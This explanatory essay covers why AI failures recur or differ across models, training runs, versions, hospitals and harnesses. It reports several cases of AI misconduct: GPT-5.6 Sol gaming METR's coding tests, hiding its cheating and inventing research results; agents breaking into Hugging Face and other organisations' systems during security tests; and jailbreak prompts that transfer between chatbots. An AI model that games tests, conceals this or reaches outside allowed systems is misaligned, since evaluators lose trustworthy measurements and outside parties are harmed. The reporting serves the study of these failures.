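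Shared architecture still seems to help the attacker. On medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) measured attack transfer rates of 91% to 93% between vision transformers, compared with 72% to 82% between convolutional networks. A hospital that replaced one transformer with another would gain little protection.

All these models classify images. Speech recognition models are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, but the examples are much harder to transfer from one model to another. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech and speaker recognition, reports that most researchers who tried to transfer examples made by this kind of calculation had little success. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues that the examples were fitted too closely to one model, and that this matters more than how similar the two models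 are. It cites an attack designed to withstand noise, which did transfer to another company's product.

Inputs that make a model fail at one task can sometimes make another model fail at a different task, if both tasks take the same kind of input. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of models that outline regions in a photograph and models that detect objects in one. An altered audio recording can't fool an image classifier, because the classifier takes only images.

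Whether a failure carries over to another model also depends on the attacker's goal. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) notes that an example built to produce one chosen wrong label rarely produces the same label in another model, although it may still cause some error. A malware detector only decides between harmful and harmless, so any error produces the label the attacker wanted. Prompts that defeat one chatbot's safeguards sometimes work on others.

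The same type of failure recurs across very different tasks and models, from digit recognition to speech recognition and from neural networks to decision trees. But an input that fools one system can fool another only if both accept the same kind of input, and how often this happens depends as much on the attacker's method as on the two models. A low transfer rate in one experiment is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

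### The wrong target

A model can also fail by doing exactly what its training asked for. Developers often can't measure what they want, so they train on something easier to measure that usually goes with it. Suppose a health system wants to find the patients who most need care, but only has records of what they cost. With the usual squared penalty, training pushes the model towards

$$m(x)=E[\text{cost}\mid x]$$

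when the aim was $E[\text{need}\mid x]$. If two patients are equally ill but one has trouble getting to a doctor, that patient costs less and receives a lower score. No distribution shift is necessary, and a model that predicted costs perfectly would still make the mistake.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial product that selects American patients for extra help. The product used predicted cost as a stand-in for need, but less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The researchers estimated that correcting the fault would raise the Black share of patients who receive extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They found the fault by comparing the scores with signs of illness, since testing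 the model on new cost records would not have revealed it.

A language model that writes software has little in common with this product, but it can also score well without doing what it is meant to do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of the coding tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts, based on how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and then tried to conceal this.

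The cheating made METR's estimate almost meaningless. METR normally counts such runs as failures, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, which gave a figure of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised it more than twentyfold, to more than 270 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR's post probably doesn't exaggerate the problem, since OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it. OpenAI's documentation, quoted by R&D World, also mentions cases of the model cheating on tasks and making up research results.

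METR tested a finished model, so its findings don't show what in the training led to the cheating. One plausible cause is reinforcement learning with an automatic checker, which rewards a program that passes the checks whether or not it does the job. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) studies models trained this way and treats using hints in the question and loopholes in the checker as one type of failure. It tests for this failure by removing the hint or loophole and seeing whether the model still succeeds. By this definition, gaming a score is also a kind of shortcut.

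The health product and the coding model had the same type of failure, but for mostly different reasons. The health product's target was cost, which reflected unequal access to care however skilful the model was. The coding model found ways to pass its tests that the testers hadn't intended, and a more skilful model might find more. Developers can therefore train the health product on a measure of illness instead, while testers of the coding model have to close loopholes and read through its work. Both groups can also check results against a second measure not used in training.

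### Causes outside the model

In *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures*, Vardhan (2026) claims that most failures in use begin in the surrounding software and procedures rather than in the model. His examples include a database change that silently breaks one of the model's inputs, measurements that arrive late, and software that sends requests to the wrong version of a model. He gives no data to show that most failures begin this way, but the examples are believable, and they apply equally to a chatbot's document database and a hospital's laboratory feed. Like the programming errors in Cummings's first lesson, they can also happen in systems without AI.

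Vardhan sums up his view by saying that reliability equals model quality times system integrity. If both factors are probabilities of working correctly, this can't be right in general, because the product is never higher than the model's quality. But he also says that good surrounding software can catch a model's errors, which would make the system more reliable than the model. Waymo's validation layer is supposed to catch errors in this way.

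People can catch errors too, but as Chu pointed out, they notice a smaller share of them once errors become rare. Suppose a model is wrong in 2% of cases and its operator notices 90% of the errors, so that 0.2% of cases go wrong unnoticed. An improved version is wrong in only 0.5% of cases, but the operator has come to trust it and notices only 40% of the errors. Then 0.3% of cases go wrong unnoticed, so the operator and the more accurate model together let more errors through than before.

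Investigators have found this kind of over-reliance in both aircraft and cars. In July 2013 an Asiana Airlines jet hit a sea wall while landing in San Francisco, killing three passengers. The pilots expected an automatic system to maintain the plane's speed, but one of them had unintentionally switched that function off, and they didn't monitor the speed closely enough to notice in time. In March 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, steered into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing the driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated both crashes, concluded that the driver had relied too much on Autopilot and had probably been distracted by a game on his phone.

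Something similar seems to happen with language models. In October 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that cited works that don't exist. Deloitte disclosed in a revised version that it had used a language model. It is unclear from the case whether reviewers had come to trust the model or never checked the references, but errors that a reader could have found with a quick search got past everyone responsible for the report.

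The type of failure and its cause are the same here even though the systems share no technology, since the jet's automatic speed control was not a trained model. The remedies transfer less well. A car can monitor whether its driver is watching the road, but a camera pointed at a consultant can't detect whether she has looked up a reference. A driver also has only seconds to respond, while a reader can go back to a doubtful citation the next day.

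Testing can also fail because of how the test is set up. In 2026, models from several developers reached outside organisations' real systems during security tests. In July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests. Irregular, a security-testing firm, tested models for both Meta and Google. When two developers use the same tester, one mistake in its set-up could cause incidents at both. Those incidents would be evidence about the tester more than about either model.

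A misconfigured test explains how a model could reach an outside system, but not why it attacked that system. During a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August 2026, concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. If so, the incident combined poor isolation with the score-gaming that METR had found in GPT-5.6 Sol, and better isolation would not fix the score-gaming.

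## Language models that share data and base models

A language model's answers depend on the text it learned from, the base model its developers started with, and the training that turned this base into an assistant. Different companies often get some of these from the same sources. Toups and colleagues couldn't check how much this sharing mattered for commercial products, but language models are easier to study because many developers publish the architecture and parameters, and public leaderboards record each model's answer to each question.

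### How models with different names become alike

Most developers train their language models on large parts of the public web. If many web pages repeat a false claim, models from different developers may repeat it too.

Models built on the same base model can also inherit its faults. Hugging Face lets anyone upload an adapted version of another developer's model, such as Meta's Llama, and its leaderboard has held more than 2,000 models.

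Developers also train models on text that other models have produced. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B by fine-tuning one of Meta's Llama models on answers from its own R1 model. The resulting model could have inherited mistakes from both companies' models, much as Distil-Whisper could have learned to imitate Whisper's invented text.

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, can also make models more alike. Developers often ask people to rate answers and then train the model to give answers like the highly rated ones. If raters at every company prefer confident answers to admissions of ignorance, all the models will learn to sound confident.

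In a monoculture, many users depend on the same model or on models that fail alike. The term comes from farming, where a single crop variety can give high yields until a disease kills all of it. The component-sharing hypothesis is that models with common components are more likely to have correlated outputs. Kim and colleagues trace it to Toups and colleagues and to earlier work by Bommasani and others.

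### Wrong answers shared by 350 models

Kim and colleagues tested this on more than 350 models, using three datasets. Two are leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, Hugging Face's and Stanford's HELM. For the third, they asked 20 models to rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and rated some of the pairs by hand for comparison.

| | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
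| Items | 12,032 questions | 14,042 questions | 1,800 pairings, 450 with human ratings |
| Measure of shared error | Same wrong answer when both err | Same wrong answer when both err | Correlation of errors |
| Average | 42% | 60% | About 0.65 |
| Expected from random picks | 12.7% | 33% | No simple baseline |
| Effect of same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points | +0.02, possibly chance |
| Effect of same architecture | +7.6 points | Not tested | Not tested |
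| Effect of both models being more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.6 points | +0.09 |

The last three rows come from a regression, which estimates how much each feature adds while the others stay the same. "More accurate" means one standard deviation above average, or better than about five in six of the models.

On Hugging Face, models with the same developer or architecture agreed on more wrong answers, which supports the component-sharing hypothesis. But two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures still gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time, three times the chance rate. The known shared components therefore account for only a small part of the agreement. On Helm, accuracy mattered much more for agreement than having the same developer.

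The 349 models form 60,726 pairs, but the estimates are less certain than they would be if those pairs were independent. Each model appears in 348 pairs, so one unusual model affects many of them.

Some pairs of models almost always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two of Meta's Llama models agreed on 97% of the questions they both got wrong, as expected, since Meta built one from the other. But Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, agreed on 99.87%. Both were wrong on about 22% of Helm's questions, or roughly 3,100, and they gave different wrong answers on only about four of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models. A common origin is the most likely explanation, though a mix-up in the leaderboard's records would produce the same result. Anyone who bought both models to check one against the other would have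 gained almost nothing, and could have found this out only by comparing their answers.

Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors could affect job applicants. Each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. If the firms had chosen at random, only 0.75^20, or 0.3%, of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so shared mistakes may not explain all of the difference.

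The same simulations show that a monoculture can have advantages. When each firm had one vacancy to fill, applicants who found a job got one they liked better, on average, if all the firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. The firms hired the best applicants most reliably when they used the latest model from each AI company. These models were more alike than randomly chosen ones, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

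### Allowing for tempting wrong answers

Kim and colleagues' baseline of random picks does not account for wrong answers that nearly every model is prone to choose. Tieman and Markou applied their correction for such answers to 38 models on ten benchmarks, and each model answered every question five times.

They also tested whether models that write alike fail alike. They had each model write 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and then compared the responses using a file compressor, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If $C(x)$ is the compressed length of text $x$, and $xy$ is the two texts joined together, their distance is

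$$\frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}$$

The distance is small if knowing the patterns in one text helps compress the other. Two texts can also seem close only because they use the same characters equally often. To remove this effect, Tieman and Markou scrambled the order of the characters, measured the distance again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the new distance didn't predict.

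The pairs that wrote most alike had an average excess agreement on wrong answers of 0.167, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The pairs that wrote most differently averaged 0.086, about half as much. After Tieman and Markou accounted for the models' accuracy and for similarity of meaning, the link between similar writing and excess agreement remained on all ten benchmarks, although on six it could have been due to chance. The link depends on the scrambling step, because without that correction, pairs with larger distances had slightly more excess agreement.

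Whether two models gave responses with similar meanings was a poor guide to whether they made the same mistakes on a test. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that different models often respond to open-ended prompts with similar ideas. Tieman and Markou used prompts from that study and saw the same pattern. GPT-4o-mini and Granite-4.1, for example, produced the same kind of pun about peanuts. But the average excess was 0.141 for the pairs whose responses were closest in meaning and 0.139 for those furthest apart.

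The excess of 0.167 in 2026 and the 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues found in 2025 are different measures, so the lower number doesn't mean that models have become less alike. The two measures can give very different numbers for the same pair of models. Suppose two models each get 30% of questions wrong, both are wrong on 15%, and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those. At least one of them is wrong on 45% of questions, and they share a wrong answer on 9%, so $W$ is 0.09 / 0.45 = 0.20. If other models' wrong answers match half the time, the $W$ expected by chance is 0.09, and the excess is (0.20 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09), or about 0.12. The two studies also used different models and questions.

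### Forecasts and estimates

When a model answers with a number, researchers can measure the size and direction of its error. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs, with a mean of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

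The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same outcome enters both models' errors. Suppose two forecasters guess at random, without any knowledge of the events or of each other's guesses. The correlation of their errors is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(o)}{\mathrm{Var}(o)+\mathrm{Var}(p)}$$

where $o$ is the outcome and $p$ the forecast. If half the events happen and the guesses have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, this is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. Two ignorant forecasters could therefore have a higher correlation than the three models did. It would be more informative to correlate the forecasts separately for the events that happened and those that didn't. Kim and colleagues' résumé figure has a similar flaw, because they subtract the same human rating from both models' ratings.

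All three models in Spiro's data overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a better sign of a common weakness. The study is also limited because it covers only three models, all now old, and uses one prompt. The models may have seen some of the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions for this reason, but the mean correlation without them was almost the same, at 0.78.

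Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, largely avoid the problem of the shared outcome. They asked 15 openly available models for rough estimates of quantities, like the amount of water a city uses in a day. All the models guessed too high for small quantities and too low for large ones. The authors removed this trend, which also removed most of the correlation that comes from subtracting the same true answer from every model's estimate. The models' errors still had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69. The models tended to miss on the same questions in the same direction, even though the questions had no answer options that could have led them to the same mistake. But most of these models were small, and the result may not hold for the largest ones.

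### Why the errors coincide

**Shared data** would explain why models from different companies make the same mistakes. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek on 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems. All four got 172 of them wrong, which Fukui attributes to their shared training text. But, as with the sepsis alerts, models that all get a yes-or-no question wrong must give the same answer. Nearly half of the 172 questions asked whether a script had a religious use, and the models may have used a broader definition of religious use than Fukui's database.

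Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear sign that models from the same family had more similar errors than other models. One possible explanation is that most of the shared error comes from something common to all the models, which could be web text in their training data or the questions themselves. None of these studies trained otherwise identical models on different texts, as Zech and colleagues did with X-rays, so they don't show how much of the shared error comes from the data.

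Faulty questions explain some of the most striking cases of models giving the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models on a benchmark of more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of those seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. When almost every model chooses the same answer and the key marks it wrong, the key is therefore worth checking first.

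Faulty questions don't explain most of the overlap. Bradley considers them exceptional, and the models also agreed more often than expected by chance on many of the other questions they all missed. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their answers as possibly wrong, and removing these changed the models' average errors only slightly.

Difficulty is harder to rule out, because Tieman and Markou's correction allows for some wrong options being more tempting than others, but not for some questions being harder than others. Suppose again that two systems each fail on 5% of inputs and find the same tenth of inputs hard, but otherwise fail independently. If half of their joint wrong answers match, the same proportion as for other models, their excess is 0.09. That is about as high as Tieman and Markou found for the pairs that differed most. This invented example shows that variation in difficulty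 alone could produce an excess of this size. But difficulty can't easily explain why the excess was twice as high for models that write alike, because all the pairs answered the same questions.

**Convergence with capability** is the most worrying explanation, because the problem would grow as models improve. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Kim and colleagues found the same. The measure used by Goel and colleagues includes the probability each model assigns to every option, so it can distinguish a near-tie from a confident choice. However, it assumes that chance errors are spread evenly across the wrong options.

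Accurate models could also appear to converge because they have few genuine errors left. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and its answer key is wrong on 20 of them. If two models each err independently on 30% of questions, they share about 88 genuine errors, and both are marked wrong on about 10 more questions where they gave the true answer. If they each err on only 3%, those numbers become about 1 and 19. The share of questions marked wrong for both models on which they gave the same answer rises to nearly 100%, although the models have not become more alike. Human ratings can have a similar effect. When two models are compared with the same ratings, the rater's errors count towards both models' measured errors, and they make up a larger share as the models' own errors shrink.

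Models may still be converging, with faulty questions exaggerating the trend. But there is also some evidence of shared mistakes that better models avoid. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found 254 programs with a fault that made them run out of time. Four models wrote 209 of them, and the strongest models wrote none.

### Beyond multiple-choice tests

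A multiple-choice test gives every model the same few wrong answers to choose from, but a chatbot writing freely can be wrong in many more ways. So two models that pick the same wrong option about a drug might give patients different advice, one harmless and the other dangerous. A test score also doesn't show whether two products would fail together after their developers have added documents, tools and filters, or whether a fix for one would work for the other.

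The multiple-choice format can also produce shared errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, which might reveal gaps in their knowledge. Apart from differences in overall skill, the strongest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali reordered the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. The pattern came mostly from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, but it shows that a pattern in wrong answers needn't reflect missing knowledge.

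Tests can also miss faults that models share. In the study of programs, some faulty solutions to the same problem failed on the same inputs because they used a slow method or too much memory. Others seemed to fail differently, but the researchers read the code and found that many had the same underlying fault, as some of Knight and Leveson's programs did. These programs would have seemed more independent than they were if the researchers had compared only their outputs.

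Developers increasingly use one language model to mark another's free-form answers. If the judge has the same misconception as the model it is marking, it will accept the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. Using a judge from another company doesn't fully solve the problem. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges and found, after accounting for the models' accuracy, that each gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled its own. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%.

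Having several models discuss a problem may not help much. When Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged the estimates of 30 copies of the same model, the error was typically only 1.7% smaller than that of a single copy. Three rounds of debate in such teams reduced the differences between the copies' estimates by 93% but left the error they shared almost unchanged. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) warns that an operator may take this kind of agreement as confirmation. Combining different models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6%, but no combination clearly beat the best single-model team.

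## One system across training runs, versions and places

Copies of one model share almost all their errors because they have the same parameters, but few AI products stay the same. Developers retrain them and release new versions, hospitals use them on different patients, and engineers change the software around them. If a system's own record no longer predicts its failures well after such a change, then differences in method can't be the only reason that lessons from one system fail to apply to another.

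### Another training run

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-50 fifty times, changing only the seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. They tested every model on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to show how well a model handles a particular difficulty. The standard deviation in the table measures how far a typical run was from the average.

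| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Heavy pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |

The runs differed about 24 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. A run's accuracy on ordinary photographs also did little to predict its accuracy on the distorted ones.

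D'Amour and colleagues attribute this to underspecification. A training set-up is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on data like the training data. If $R(m)$ is the average penalty of model $m$ on such data, training can return any model in the set

$$\{\,m : R(m)\le R_{\min}+\varepsilon\,\}$$

where $R_{\min}$ is the lowest achievable penalty and $\varepsilon$ is small. All these models pass the ordinary test, so the test can't show which of them the developer has. The seed may decide.

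If a shortcut makes a model more accurate on the ordinary test, as identifying the hospital did for the chest X-ray models, training will tend to produce it whatever the seed. In underspecification, a cue adds almost nothing to accuracy, so one run may rely on it and another may not. D'Amour and colleagues found this when they trained BERT, an early language model, from five seeds and fine-tuned each result 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between their gender-occupation associations and American employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

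A test of any one training run on the pixelated photographs would have shown that models trained with this recipe do badly on them, since even a run three standard deviations above the average would get only 27% right. One run was therefore enough to predict the type of failure in the others and their rough failure rate. D'Amour and colleagues' conclusion that a stress test describes one trained model, and not its architecture or learning algorithm, is too strong for the pixelated photographs.

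The runs also failed on many of the same inputs. Two runs gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary photographs on average, so exactly one of them was right on at most 16%. Each run failed on about 24%, so both must have failed on at least 16%. When one run failed on a photograph, the other therefore also failed at least two-thirds of the time, compared with 24% if their failures were independent. This fits the earlier finding that image classifiers with different starting numbers make more similar errors than classifiers with different methods.

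Language models may vary more. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared how often each of about 3,200 prompts got past the safety training of 150 small models. The average correlation was 0.984 between models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 between separate runs on the same data and 0.779 between runs on different data. Which prompts caused failures therefore depended more on the run than on the data. The overall failure rate seemed to depend more on the data, which accounted for about 49% of the variation between models, compared with 32% for the run, though both estimates are very uncertain.

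Chang and colleagues also repeated one run with its original seed on different hardware. The new model was hardly more similar to the original than a model trained with a different seed. Reusing the recipe and the seed is therefore not enough to reproduce a model's failures, and a developer who wants the same model again has to copy its parameters.

These models had at most a billion parameters, and the largest models may vary less between runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that models trained with different seeds first became more alike and then moved apart. Larger models later became more alike again, but the smallest never did, and agreement was less reliable on rare words than on common ones.

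### Another version

A new version of a model usually differs from the old one in its training data or procedure, not only in its seed. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines five updates of openly available language models, such as Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, and counts the questions that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. For example, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the new versions got wrong 25% to 29% of the questions that the old versions had answered correctly, although overall accuracy rose in four of the five updates.

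Luck probably explains part of this. Llama 3 got 32% of the questions right. If it had learned some of the answers and picked at random among ten options for the rest, about a quarter of its right answers were lucky. A new version that also picked at random would get nine in ten of those questions wrong, which could account for most of the 29% lost in that update. The old versions had also given most of the lost answers a low probability, which fits this explanation.

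A lucky guess is much less likely in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that models had to answer with a number. The new versions got wrong between 2.6% and 23.6% of the problems the old versions had got right, even though accuracy rose in all five updates. Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs that would identify these lost answers in advance, but none worked best for every task and update. Anyone who depends on particular answers has to test them again on the new version.

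Updates can also change behavior that the prompt doesn't specify. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested whether the outputs of GPT-4o and Llama 3 still met a list of requirements after updates. The new version did worse in 22.9% of cases. Compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the requirements left out of the prompt, almost twice the share for stated ones. After one small GPT-4o update, outputs were 48% less likely to be easy to skim. This is another case of underspecification, but one that the operator can reduce by writing the requirement into the prompt.

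Sometimes it is hard to tell whether a system has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test in which database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check on one day and failed a check for safe encoding on the next. The suspected cause in the paper is an unannounced change in the provider's infrastructure. But random token sampling could also have produced the different results, and two attempts are too few to tell which explanation is right.

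### What an old record says about a replacement

An old system's record can support a claim about its replacement. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) lists the past failures of similar software among the evidence that can be used in a Bayesian assessment, which expresses the assessor's uncertainty as probabilities. Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao wrote a 2020 paper about software replaced by a version thought to be better.

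The assessor needs two probabilities: that the old system was good enough, and that the new one is at least as good. If $r_{\text{old}}$ and $r_{\text{new}}$ are the failure rates and $r$ is the highest acceptable rate, then

$$P(r_{\text{new}}\le r)\;\ge\;P(r_{\text{old}}\le r)+P(r_{\text{new}}\le r_{\text{old}})-1$$

because the new system can exceed $r$ only if the old one did or if the new one is worse. An assessor who is 95% sure of the old system and 90% sure that the new one is no worse can be at least 85% sure of the new one. The 90% needs evidence of its own. A higher benchmark score may not provide it if the operator's inputs differ from the benchmark's.

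Treating a better system as if it were the old one can make an assessor overconfident. Suppose an old system fails either once in 10 uses or once in 1,000, and both rates are equally likely. Its developers fix the worst faults, so the new system fails once in 100 uses if the old rate was one in 10, and still fails once in 1,000 if that was the old rate. The new system then passes 100 tests in a row. An assessor who treats it as the old system would almost rule out the higher rate and expect about one failure in 1,000 uses. An assessor who accounts for the fixes would still see a 29% chance that the system fails once in 100 uses, and would expect about one failure in 280 uses overall.

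The new system is never worse than the old one, but its remaining faults are harder to detect. A system that fails once in 100 uses has a 37% chance of passing all 100 tests, so under the new pair of possible rates, the expected failure rate of a system that passes is about 3.6 in 1,000. An assessor who carries over the old pair will instead conclude that the new system almost certainly fails once in 1,000 uses, because a rate of one in 10 would almost certainly have shown up in the tests.

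### Another hospital

A system can perform very differently in a new place, as the sepsis score did. Outside researchers tested its first version at various hospitals, including in a 2021 study led by Wong, and several found that it performed poorly. Tuttle and colleagues report that its AUC in these evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The evaluations also used different methods, so differences between hospitals don't explain all of this variation.

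Wong and colleagues later used a single definition of sepsis and a single counting method at four American health systems. The table shows the results for the second version.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged hospital stays with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
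| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The sites with the highest AUCs also had the most sepsis that began in the emergency department. Wong and colleagues suggest that infections patients already have on arrival are easier to detect than those that develop in hospital. The researchers left the patients in the last row out of the analysis, so Michigan's results exclude nearly a third of its septic patients.

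The table alone can't show that place caused the differences, because each site had fine-tuned the second version on its own patients. The first version is a better test because its weights were fixed. Its AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the same four groups of patients, so an unchanged model can evidently do well in one hospital and badly in another.

The second version outperformed the first at all four sites. A fifth hospital could reasonably expect the same, but it would need local data to predict its own AUC or choose a threshold.

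*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* covers five Epic models, including ones that predict readmissions and missed appointments. Outside evaluations found lower and more variable AUCs than Epic had reported. This is a reason to test Epic's other models locally, even those that do quite different tasks.

### Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on new data?

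A hospital choosing between two models may know only how well each did on data like its training data. If the more accurate model on familiar data is usually also the more accurate one elsewhere, the hospital can at least choose well. According to Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Miller and colleagues found in 2021 that this is very often the case. Across many models, the two accuracies lay close to a line of the form

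$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{familiar}})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. With $\alpha=-0.5$ and $\beta=1$, for example, a model with 84% accuracy on familiar data would have 69% on the new data, and one with 97.7% would have 93%.

When models' results follow such a line, a researcher can test several models on the new data to find $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and then estimate how an untested model will do. But finding the line requires results from the new place, because the familiar data don't show how steep or how low it is.

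Teney and colleagues also describe a large study by Wenzel and colleagues that found the line on only some datasets. On the others, either models with similar accuracy on familiar data differed widely on new data, as in D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, or every model did badly on the new data.

Teney and colleagues found cases of the reverse relation in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. They took ten networks trained from different seeds and retrained the last layer of each one many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. Among the retrained versions of nearly every network, those that did better on images from the familiar hospitals tended to do worse on images from new ones. A model can become more accurate at familiar hospitals by relying on a cue that is misleading at others, as the chest X-ray models did.

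The reversal was faint among normally trained models, whose accuracy on familiar data varied little. It became obvious only when the researchers forced models to rely on different features during training, which few developers would do for a product. But they also found reversals of varying strength on four of five other datasets without that method. They argue that earlier studies missed such cases by comparing too narrow a range of models, often after the same amount of training. Naganuma and colleagues later tried more training settings and also found relationships that don't fit a single line.

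A buyer can therefore reasonably use accuracy on familiar data as a first guess at which model will do better elsewhere. This guess is least reliable when a model can predict the answer from a local cue, such as a hospital's equipment.

### Other software around the same model

A model can perform very differently without any change to its parameters or its test questions. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. A language model plays through a harness, software that passes it the state of the game and carries out its moves. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's flagship model with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from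 one move to the next and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is large at every setting. Raising effort from low to maximum more than tripled the score with the Standard harness but barely changed it with the Provider Adapter.

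ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Neither score is the model's true ability, and comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness.

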